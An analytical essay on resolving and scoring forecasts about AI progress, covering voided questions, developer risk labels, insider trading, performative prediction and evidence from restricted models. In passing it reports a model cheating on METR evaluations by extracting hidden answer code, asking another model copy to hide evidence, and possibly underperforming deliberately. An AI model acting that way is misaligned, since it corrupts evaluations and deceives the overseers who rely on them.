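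If judges void some questions about uncertain events, the chance of Yes among the remaining questions equals the true chance only when Yes and No questions are equally likely to be voided. Suppose a hundred questions ask whether various developers will report a dangerous capability, and the true chance is 30 percent each time. If developers tend to rewrite a rule when one of their models is about to cross it, judges might void half of the 30 Yes questions but only a tenth of the 70 No questions. That leaves 15 Yes and 63 No, so only 19 percent of the remaining questions are Yes.

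| Forecast on every question | Mean Brier, all 100 questions | Mean Brier, the 78 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | 0.210 | 0.167 |
| 20% (too low) | 0.220 | 0.155 |

Voiding makes both forecasters look better and puts the one who was wrong ahead. Adding more questions would not fix this, because the same kind of question would keep being voided.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's rewrite fit this pattern. In the Deep Research card of February 2025, the company described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats and said it expected them to cross the High threshold soon. Voiding the CBRN question in May would therefore have removed a question that was becoming more likely to resolve Yes, and that the crowd had put at only 30 percent. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have rewritten the framework to escape a High rating in biology, because it announced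 one under the new rules three months later. There is less evidence about persuasion. OpenAI may have dropped the category because it saw little risk of catastrophe there, in which case a No was likely, but a company might equally drop a category that was becoming inconvenient.

### Voiding, successor rules and named judges

Voiding a question at least means the judge doesn't have to invent an answer. It was probably the right choice for the persuasion question, since OpenAI had stopped publishing the rating and nothing replaced it. But besides the possible bias, voiding lets the developer cancel a question by editing a document. It also gives no credit to someone who correctly predicted that OpenAI would abandon the category.

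A successor rule names what replaces the original scale or test, so that the question can still be resolved. The Manifold market *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, based on a question from AI Digest's next survey, has such a rule for an OpenAI test of AI research skill. If OpenAI changes the set of tasks, the latest official version counts. If OpenAI publishes no results in 2026, the question becomes ambiguous.

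Traders knew this from the start, which is much better than having the organisers choose a mapping after they know the results. But the rule also lets OpenAI change the difficulty of the tasks. If it replaced easy tasks with hard ones, the best score could fall even as its models improved. Like any other voiding rule, the clause on missing results is weak because a company may be more willing to publish some scores than others.

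A question can specify the old rule so that later changes don't affect the outcome. For example, it could ask whether a model would count as High under OpenAI's December 2024 framework. Somebody must then apply the old definition, however, and the necessary tests may be private or too dangerous to publish. For CBRN, an outside judge would have had to decide whether a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, which OpenAI itself was unsure about.

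The remaining option is to name a judge in advance to rule on whatever the written criteria don't cover. The 2025 survey did something similar. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland explains that he was in charge of resolution decisions and choosing the scoring method, so he had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. Anonymity removed the temptation of public credit, but a judge who made no forecast would be easier to trust. In the May write-up he co-wrote, Lifland had also expected to void the CBRN question. It was reasonable to change that view after ChatGPT agent came out in July, but the change shows that naming a judge doesn't tell forecasters how the judge will rule.

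Forecasters also need to know whether the judge will follow the letter of the criteria or their purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power, which counted his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, this might include missing an important meeting because he was stuck in a lift. On the CBRN question, a literal reading favours No or a void, while the purpose, tracking dangerous capabilities, favours Yes. A successor clause and a judge who follows a declared standard would together have handled this case better than either alone, though neither could have supplied a persuasion rating.

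### A declaration is a decision

Test scores inform a risk rating but don't determine it. Under the original framework, OpenAI's Preparedness team used "indicators" that linked test results to possible risk levels. When a model reached or approached an indicator's threshold, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, analysed the evidence further and decided on the level. For o1-preview, the group gave the version with safety training the same ratings as the version without it, "to err on the side of caution".

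OpenAI could deploy only models rated medium or below after safety measures, and could continue developing only those rated high or below. A rating above medium could therefore delay a product, which gave the company a reason to avoid giving one. Version 2 gives management wide discretion. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines how strongly the text commits the company to various actions, on a scale from "allows" to "demands". It finds that the framework requests evaluations in a few areas and demands none, and that it allows the chief executive to override the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

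OpenAI used its discretion to classify ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk as a precaution. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the same point to Fortune (2025). Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, called ChatGPT agent the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk. The safeguards included training the model to refuse suspicious requests and sending some of them to experts for review. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card uses almost the same "definitive evidence" wording.

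A sensible company might declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold even when it probably hasn't. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and L the loss from lacking necessary ones. Declaring has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)C is less than pL, or when p is greater than C / (C + L). If L is nine times C, the company should declare as soon as p exceeds 10 percent. A forecaster who sees a 20 percent chance that the model has the capability could then be almost certain that the company will declare.

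This affects what we can learn from the survey. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much language models could help people create biological weapons. Part of its evidence is a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated such help. OpenAI's High label is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone could have judged the capability correctly and still failed to predict the label if they didn't expect OpenAI to apply it before it had proof.

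Epoch AI also suggests that respondents overestimated OpenAI's incentive to underreport risk. The early declaration is consistent with this, but readers can't tell from the label alone how much the company's own estimate of p had risen.

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings followed a similar course at first. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

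With GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI did not declare the model Critical as soon as it had doubts. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On September 1, it declared Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026). A question that required a declaration by the end of August would have resolved No by one day, while one that required only that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level would have resolved Yes.

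In 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent the High label for biological capability because it could not rule that capability out. It did not immediately give Astra the Critical label, even though it could not rule out the relevant capability there either. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since Critical is a more serious level and the evidence was different. But a forecaster who had learned from the ChatGPT agent case that OpenAI applies a label as soon as it has serious doubts would have predicted Astra's label too early.

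### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used AI Safety Levels (ASL), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 because of the model's improved CBRN abilities. This was another precaution, since Anthropic had not yet established that the model required ASL-3.

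The next obvious question to forecast was when Anthropic would place a model at ASL-4. Under the old policy, a forecaster could predict this from the model's capabilities, because crossing the relevant threshold triggered a requirement for stricter safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and published safety plans. It also dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Crossing an old threshold therefore no longer had all the consequences the forecast relied on.

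Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows how hard it is to translate between the two versions of the company's rules. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed a threshold called CB-2, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons, even though the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Someone resolving an old forecasting question about ASL-4 would have to compare that finding with the earlier definition, and two careful people could disagree about the result.

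If the question requires Anthropic to use the label "ASL-4", it may resolve No simply because the company now reports on other thresholds. A judge who voids the question would discard a forecast to which evidence about capabilities is still relevant. A question about the safeguards Anthropic actually applies would remain more usable after the policy rewrite, because the company can describe them under any name. But it would measure protection, which a company can strengthen without its models becoming more capable.

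### Insiders in release markets

Employees often know about a release or a risk rating before the public does, and prediction markets let people profit from such knowledge. Accrue's *What day will OpenAI release a new frontier model* lists 24 markets on OpenAI's next release date, with a total volume of 10.1 million dollars. The market for December 11 accounted for 9.2 million dollars of that and resolved Yes. The main resolution source was official information from OpenAI, whose staff already knew the release plan.

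OpenAI's naming decisions also matter in these markets. A successor such as GPT-5.2 counts as a new frontier model, but a cheaper or task-specific version of an existing model does not. An employee who knows only the product's name may therefore know how a market will resolve.

Insider trades usually make the price more accurate, because someone with reliable news buys until the price reflects it. They also make the market a poor test of forecasting. If a market stands at 40 percent for 29 days, jumps to 99 percent on the last day when an insider buys, and the release happens, the final price has a Brier score of 0.0001. The daily scores average 0.348. An outsider who said 60 percent throughout scores 0.16, which is far worse than the final price but far better than the market's average over the month.

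An evaluator comparing a market with a survey should therefore use prices from the time of the survey. This removes the late jump and makes the comparison fairer to forecasters who had to commit early. It doesn't exclude all private information, since some employees know about plans months ahead.

Insiders can also drive other traders away. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a dealer who cannot tell informed traders from uninformed ones. If an event has a 50 percent chance, a tenth of traders know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random, then the chance of Yes after a buy order is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 percent. To break even, the dealer must sell at 55 and buy at 45. If 40 percent of traders are informed, those prices move to 70 and 30. Outsiders whose estimates fall between the two prices then have little reason to trade,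 so the market collects fewer of their forecasts.

The problem is worse if the insider can influence the event. A manager who has bet against a release this week could find a reason to delay it. A member of a committee that assigns risk levels could bet that it will declare a particular level and then argue for that level. The price would still look accurate afterwards, but the bet would have helped cause the outcome.

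### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect events even if nobody has bet on it or has bad intentions. Suppose people publicly predict that a company will soon sell a model with dangerous cyber abilities. A government may respond by pressing the company to hold the model back, so the forecast makes the sale less likely.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. They call a prediction "performatively stable" if it is best given the conditions it creates, and "performatively optimal" if it gives the lowest loss after accounting for its own influence. The two can differ.

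Let p be the published forecast, and let the chance of the event be 0.8 − 0.5p. If everyone calls the event impossible, its chance is 80 percent. If everyone calls it certain, the chance falls to 30 percent. A self-consistent forecast must equal the chance that it produces:

p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p = 0.8 / 1.5 ≈ 0.533

If a forecaster keeps revising a public forecast to match the new chance, the forecasts approach about 53 percent. Starting at 80 percent, they go to 40, 60, 50, 55, 52.5 and so on. They settle because each revision is half the size of the previous one. If the public reacted more strongly, so that a one-point change in the forecast moved the chance by more than a point, the revisions would grow.

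But 0.533 does not give the best expected Brier score. Writing f for the chance of the event, the expected score is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = f − 2pf + p²

Substituting f = 0.8 − 0.5p gives 2p² − 2.1p + 0.8, which is lowest at p = 2.1 / 4 = 0.525. The chance of the event is then 53.75 percent, so the forecaster does best by publishing a number 1.25 percentage points below what they believe. This small error improves the expected score because a slightly lower forecast makes the event more likely, moving its chance further from 50 percent, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

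The gain here is negligible, as the expected score falls only from 0.2489 to 0.2488. It becomes large when a forecast helps to fulfil itself. Suppose a confident public forecast of a launch encourages the company to launch, so that a forecast of p makes the chance of a launch 0.1 + 0.8p. The only self-consistent forecast is 50 percent, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of 0 percent lowers the chance to 10 percent, and a forecast of 100 percent raises it to 90 percent. Both have an expected score of 0.1. The self-consistent forecast therefore has the worst expected score, and a scoring rule that is proper for ordinary events rewards extreme forecasts.

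*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for yes-or-no questions, if a forecast's influence is bounded, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report as close as one likes to a self-consistent one. The paper also proves that no scoring rule can do this in general for questions with more than two possible outcomes. Many AI markets have more than two outcomes because they divide a score or a date into several brackets.

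Few AI forecasts are influential enough to have much effect on a developer's decisions. It's very unlikely that nine people on Metaculus altered OpenAI's risk ratings. AI Digest also kept individual predictions private by default, according to its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, although it published the medians in May.

OpenAI predicted in February 2025 that its own models would soon cross the High threshold in biology. In June it warned again that future models would carry a higher risk of helping people develop bioweapons (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*). In July it applied the High label to ChatGPT agent. The warnings were useful to anyone preparing for such models, but they deserve little credit as predictions of the label, because OpenAI also assigned it.

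## What can outsiders learn about a model they cannot freely use?

A developer decides who may test a restricted model, for how long and in which version, though it can't choose a benchmark score as freely as a risk label. Outsiders learn about the model from the developer's system card and published outputs, evaluators with early access, selected customers, tests of the public version, and incident reports.

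All this evidence shows what a model can do more reliably than what it can't. If a model solves a problem without cheating, it has the ability to solve it. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the tester may also have given it poor prompts, too little computing power or no way to keep notes, or a safety filter may have blocked the request. Testers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model's best performance, and they can rarely be sure they have achieved it. Easy tests can also hide ability, because a model that solves every problem gets the same score whether it is slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

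A score is usually a lower limit on a model's capability, but it can be too high if the model cheated, had seen the answers in training, or relied on a setup that its users won't have.

### The developer's system card

The developer's staff can test a model with its safeguards off, for as long as they like and with the tools that suit it best. Outsiders can repeat some of these tests after release, but only on the version they can buy.

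The likely bias depends on the ability being tested. A company looking for customers has a reason to choose benchmarks and settings that suit its model, but a weak test is more convenient when a dangerous ability would require costly safeguards. Readers may not know about a conflict of interest when they see the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark came to light only after one of the company's models set a record on it.

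An early score can also be accurate for the tested version but too high for the released product. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, found that the o3 model OpenAI released did worse than the preview the foundation had tested earlier. A forecasting question about "o3's score" could therefore have had two correct answers, one for each version.

Some system cards include a section by an outside evaluator. For the Claude Opus 5.5 card, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran five sets of tasks, which left little time for elicitation. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR examined how much the model might speed up AI research and did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds.

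A system card may also describe a model that is no longer the company's best. In its card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR later estimated 1.9 and attributed the difference to its use of data on newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

### Evaluators with early access

METR's closest look at a developer so far ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, when it had access to Anthropic's records on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

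When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR (2026) says these terms did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. If a company used such a right, the published findings would probably be too reassuring.

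Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. METR's March estimate was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its public page in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The difficulty comes from the curve that METR fits to predict a model's chance of success from the length of a task. A simple curve of this type is

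chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 70 percent of 8-hour tasks. If b is 1, its horizon is about 19 hours, but if b is 0.5, it is about 44 hours. Only its results on longer tasks can show which is right, and METR had few tasks that long. In an essay on the method's limits, one of its developers at METR adds that most of the longer tasks have no recorded human completion times, so their lengths are themselves estimates.

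"At least 16 hours" is less certain than it sounds. The test could not measure how far above 16 hours the model's horizon lay, but the interval includes values well below 16, so a cautious reader would use 8.5 hours as the lower limit.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

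| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts attempts that involve cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed without cheating, two fail without cheating and five involve cheating. Its success rate is 30 percent if the cheating attempts count as failures, 80 percent if they count as successes, and 60 percent if the tester discards them.

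Counting all cheating attempts as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding the answer key. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval in that row extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that even 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

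METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That conclusion may well be right, but the scores came from the developer, and a judgement based on the trend can't also be evidence that the trend continued.

Sol ranks below Mythos Preview by METR's usual method, but their intervals overlap from 8.5 to 40 hours. METR's essay explains that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. Even so, according to the essay, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. Measurement error will mostly determine whether a forecast that depends on such a difference comes true.

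Leaked questions can raise scores too. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. Keeping the questions secret helps, but a developer that hosts its own model receives every question the evaluator sends and could store it. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private and publishing what the test measures and how it works. Outsiders could then judge the test's design but not repeat the result.

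### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested humans on all the games and found that every one was solvable. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra quoted ARC Prize on the model's results, so ARC Prize had tested the model before customers could use it.

Astra scored very differently depending on how the harness handled the model's memory. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

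| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Increasing Astra's reasoning effort improved its scores much less than giving it a better memory. Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first, and at a slightly lower cost. In the Standard harness, it scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A tester who had tried only the low setting there would have put Astra's ability at 17.5 percent.

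Both headline scores are correct. The 99.9 percent score is better evidence of whether Astra can solve these games at all, but the 62.7 percent score is more useful for comparing it with other companies' models, because the Standard harness treats all models alike.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage made the same comparison. The score rose about eightfold between the two models when both used the Standard harness, but almost thirteenfold in the mixed comparison.

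A harness can also give a model abilities that the test was meant to exclude. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third set-up, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and search programs for individual games. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The results are still useful for estimating what users with the same tools could achieve.

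### Selected customers and the public version

Customers with early access can try a model on their own work, which may be much messier than a benchmark. Their reports can establish that the model was useful for a particular job, but other people can check this only if the customer publishes the task and the result. The developer also chooses which customers get early access. Reports of single successes tend to make a model look more reliable than it is, because few people write about their failed attempts. But customers new to a model may miss much of what it can do.

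Outsiders can learn more from a test that covers both restricted and public models. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in eleven fields. It included Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was then open only to selected cybersecurity teams. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 percent, followed by Carbon with 10.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6.

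According to SemiAnalysis, safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those fields, Astra moves from third place to first. Carbon scored highest in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to Carbon's looser filters. So someone who used the overall ranking to judge which company had the most capable model could have picked the wrong one because of differences in safety policy.

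Anyone who pays for a public model can test it, so the results are the easiest evidence to check. In fields with filters, however, they are also the most likely to understate the model's abilities. Testing the same model with and without filters would show by how much, but only the developer can arrange that. SemiAnalysis removed the affected fields from the average, which gives a fairer ranking but no information about the abilities that the filters block.

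Another reason GDPx scores may be too high is that its tasks were written by fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. If the AI companies have bought similar tasks from these start-ups, they have trained their models for the test, even if nobody leaked an answer.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

Mathematical proofs are unusual because outsiders can check them without using the model that wrote them. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI said that the internal model that produced it was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which had gone on sale days earlier. On October 6, the company published 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, apparently the same one, in 372 groups of related results. By the end of November, outsiders still could not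 use the model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

About 42 percent of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The AI blogger Zvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. The 42 percent is an average over many fields. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found only one with a formal proof.

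A Lean check establishes that the formal statement follows from the rules of mathematics. It does not establish that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a false proof, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The statement was that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The false proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when it is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra corrected the mistake and returned a different proof, which Lean accepted. Anyone who looked only at Lean's result would have believed the original argument was sound.

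Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One bound claimed in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. OpenAI says this may be because its models came up with two distinct proofs. Such mismatches matter a great deal to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, but less to a forecaster who asks only whether an AI system solved the problem, as long as the theorem in Lean is the one people meant. Hansen thinks it is, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

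Lean also can't show how much help the model had. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed a group of 10,000 AI agents in the Navier–Stokes work. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alone alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. The company denied this, and a valid proof doesn't settle the dispute.

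The October results came mostly from one standard procedure, which makes them better evidence of what the model can do on its own. But they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group of results answers one problem, the success rate is about 9 percent; if each manuscript answers one, it is 18 percent. Both figures leave out any solutions that OpenAI didn't think significant enough to publish. They also depend on how easy the problems were, and OpenAI has not released the ones the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to release them.

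Some of the questions were so specialised that several mathematicians suspect the model chose them. If so, a success rate on these problems would be even weaker evidence of how the model would do on a list someone else wrote.

The thinking time required is just as uncertain. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, not counting failed attempts. If all 4,000 attempts took three hours each, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups.

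OpenAI had left a similar gap two months earlier, when it published ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives the total cost of the tokens needed to solve "these problems" as roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) read this as up to $2,000 per problem, which would make the total as much as ten times higher. He also noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

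Published proofs don't show that only the unreleased model could have found them. Zvi quotes a user who says his agents had already solved some of the October problems using public models. An outsider could test this by giving a public model the whole collection of problems. But the answers are now online, so the model would have to work without internet access and have finished training before October 6.

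Outsiders have none of this evidence if the developer announces a result but withholds the proof. On October 26, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe elementary particles. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. Until the committee or someone else confirms the proof, a forecaster has only the company's claim as evidence.

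### Incident reports

An incident report describes something a model did outside the tasks its operators intended, such as getting around a restriction. It can be strong evidence of an ability, because nobody was trying to elicit it. The affected organisation can compare the report with its own records, and a developer can let outside investigators examine what happened. But a report rarely includes the number of similar runs in which nothing happened, so it is better evidence that the model could do something under certain conditions than of how often it would.

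Incident reports mostly understate what models can do, because someone has to notice an incident and then decide to disclose it. But they can overstate what the product can do if the model was running without its usual safeguards or with unusually broad access.

A lack of incidents is harder to interpret than incidents the developer has caught. OpenAI told METR about cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it fairly reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer incidents, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment, so a poor result on a dangerous task could in principle be deliberate.

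### A lower and an upper limit

Because the evidence is so uneven, a lower and an upper limit describe a capability better than a single score. For the unreleased mathematics model, a cautious lower limit counts only the main results with a Lean proof. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, that is about 156 solved problems, or 4 percent of the 4,000. For the upper limit, OpenAI says the number of unsolved problems is in the thousands. That means at least 2,000, so the model solved at most half.

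| Model and ability | Who had access | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 50% time horizon | METR in March 2026, partners from April | 8.5 hours | None that METR's tasks can support |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 50% time horizon | METR by June 2026, and OpenAI had set customer prices by August 1 | 5 hours | None that METR's tasks can support |
| GPT-6 Astra, share of ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize before launch, customers from September 3, 2026 | 99.9% | 100%, the maximum score |
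| Unreleased mathematics model, share of 4,000 problems | Nobody outside OpenAI by late November 2026 | About 4% | About 50% |

The two lower limits for time horizons are the bottom ends of METR's confidence intervals, with cheating counted as failure for Sol. They apply only to METR's software tasks. According to METR's essay, horizons for visual computer work are 40 to 100 times shorter.

To establish an upper limit on a model's ability, a tester has to show that the model fails even with every reasonable advantage. The model must run without safety filters, with the developer's best harness and a large budget, and the tester must check that it isn't failing deliberately. The tasks must also be possible. All the models scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx, which suggests a real limit, but a mistake in the tasks or the marking could produce the same result. ARC Prize avoids this doubt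 by having people solve its games first.

Repeated failure gives a numerical limit. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate p that remains plausible at the 95 percent level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to p = 3 / n. Sixty failures put the success rate below about 5 percent, and three hundred put it below 1 percent. But this only covers the set-up in the test. If the prompt is bad, it will be just as bad on the three-hundredth attempt.

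Harder tests can set upper limits on the capabilities of models that have outgrown older tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's new evaluations of public models, which use much longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The models did much worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

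Records from inside the companies would help even more, because employees use the newest models on real work and have good reason to get the most out of them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. But the companies choose what to release, and Naam found no comparable data from Anthropic.

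An upper limit on a model's capability should be dated if it is based on the model's failures, because somebody may later find a better way to use the same model. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level by late July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of that game after the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

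## How is a forecast scored when the outcome is late or only partly known?

A successful test shows that a milestone was reached by the test date, but not exactly when. An evaluator can still score forecasts against this partial evidence if the forecasters gave probabilities for a range of dates rather than a single best guess.

Let F(t) be the probability a forecaster gives to the milestone happening by date t. F rises over time but may level off below 100 percent if the forecaster thinks the milestone may never happen. The probability that it happens after date a and by date b is F(b) − F(a).

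In this example, the milestone is a time horizon of three hours at an 80 percent success rate. Two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, predicted at the end of 2025 when an AI model would reach it.

| | January | February | March | April | May | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5% | 8% | 12% | 15% | 15% | 45% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Statisticians call an outcome censored if they know only a range in which it lies. The date of an event is right-censored if they know only that it falls after a date c, left-censored if they know only that it falls before c, and interval-censored if they know only that it falls between two dates. The terms come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death.

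Unlike a doctor's visit in June, which shows that the patient was still alive, a developer's silence in June doesn't show that it had no model with a given ability. The lack of an announcement by June right-censors the announcement date but gives very little information about when the capability was reached. An evaluator who treats silence as proof that the capability doesn't exist yet will give good scores to forecasts of slow progress that may be wrong.

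### Log scores for dates

The log score suits censored dates because it needs only the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever the evaluator knows.

Nothing has happened by c: −ln(1 − F(c))

It happened by c, at an unknown date: −ln F(c)

It happened after a and by b: −ln(F(b) − F(a))

METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the model to its public page on May 8. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the model's 80 percent time horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes. The previous best was 1.5 hours, so Mythos Preview was the first model on METR's list to pass three hours.

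| What the question is about | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The month METR published the result (May) | 1.90 | 2.30 |
| The month METR measured it (March) | 2.12 | 2.30 |
| Whether a model had the ability by the end of March (yes) | 1.39 | 1.20 |
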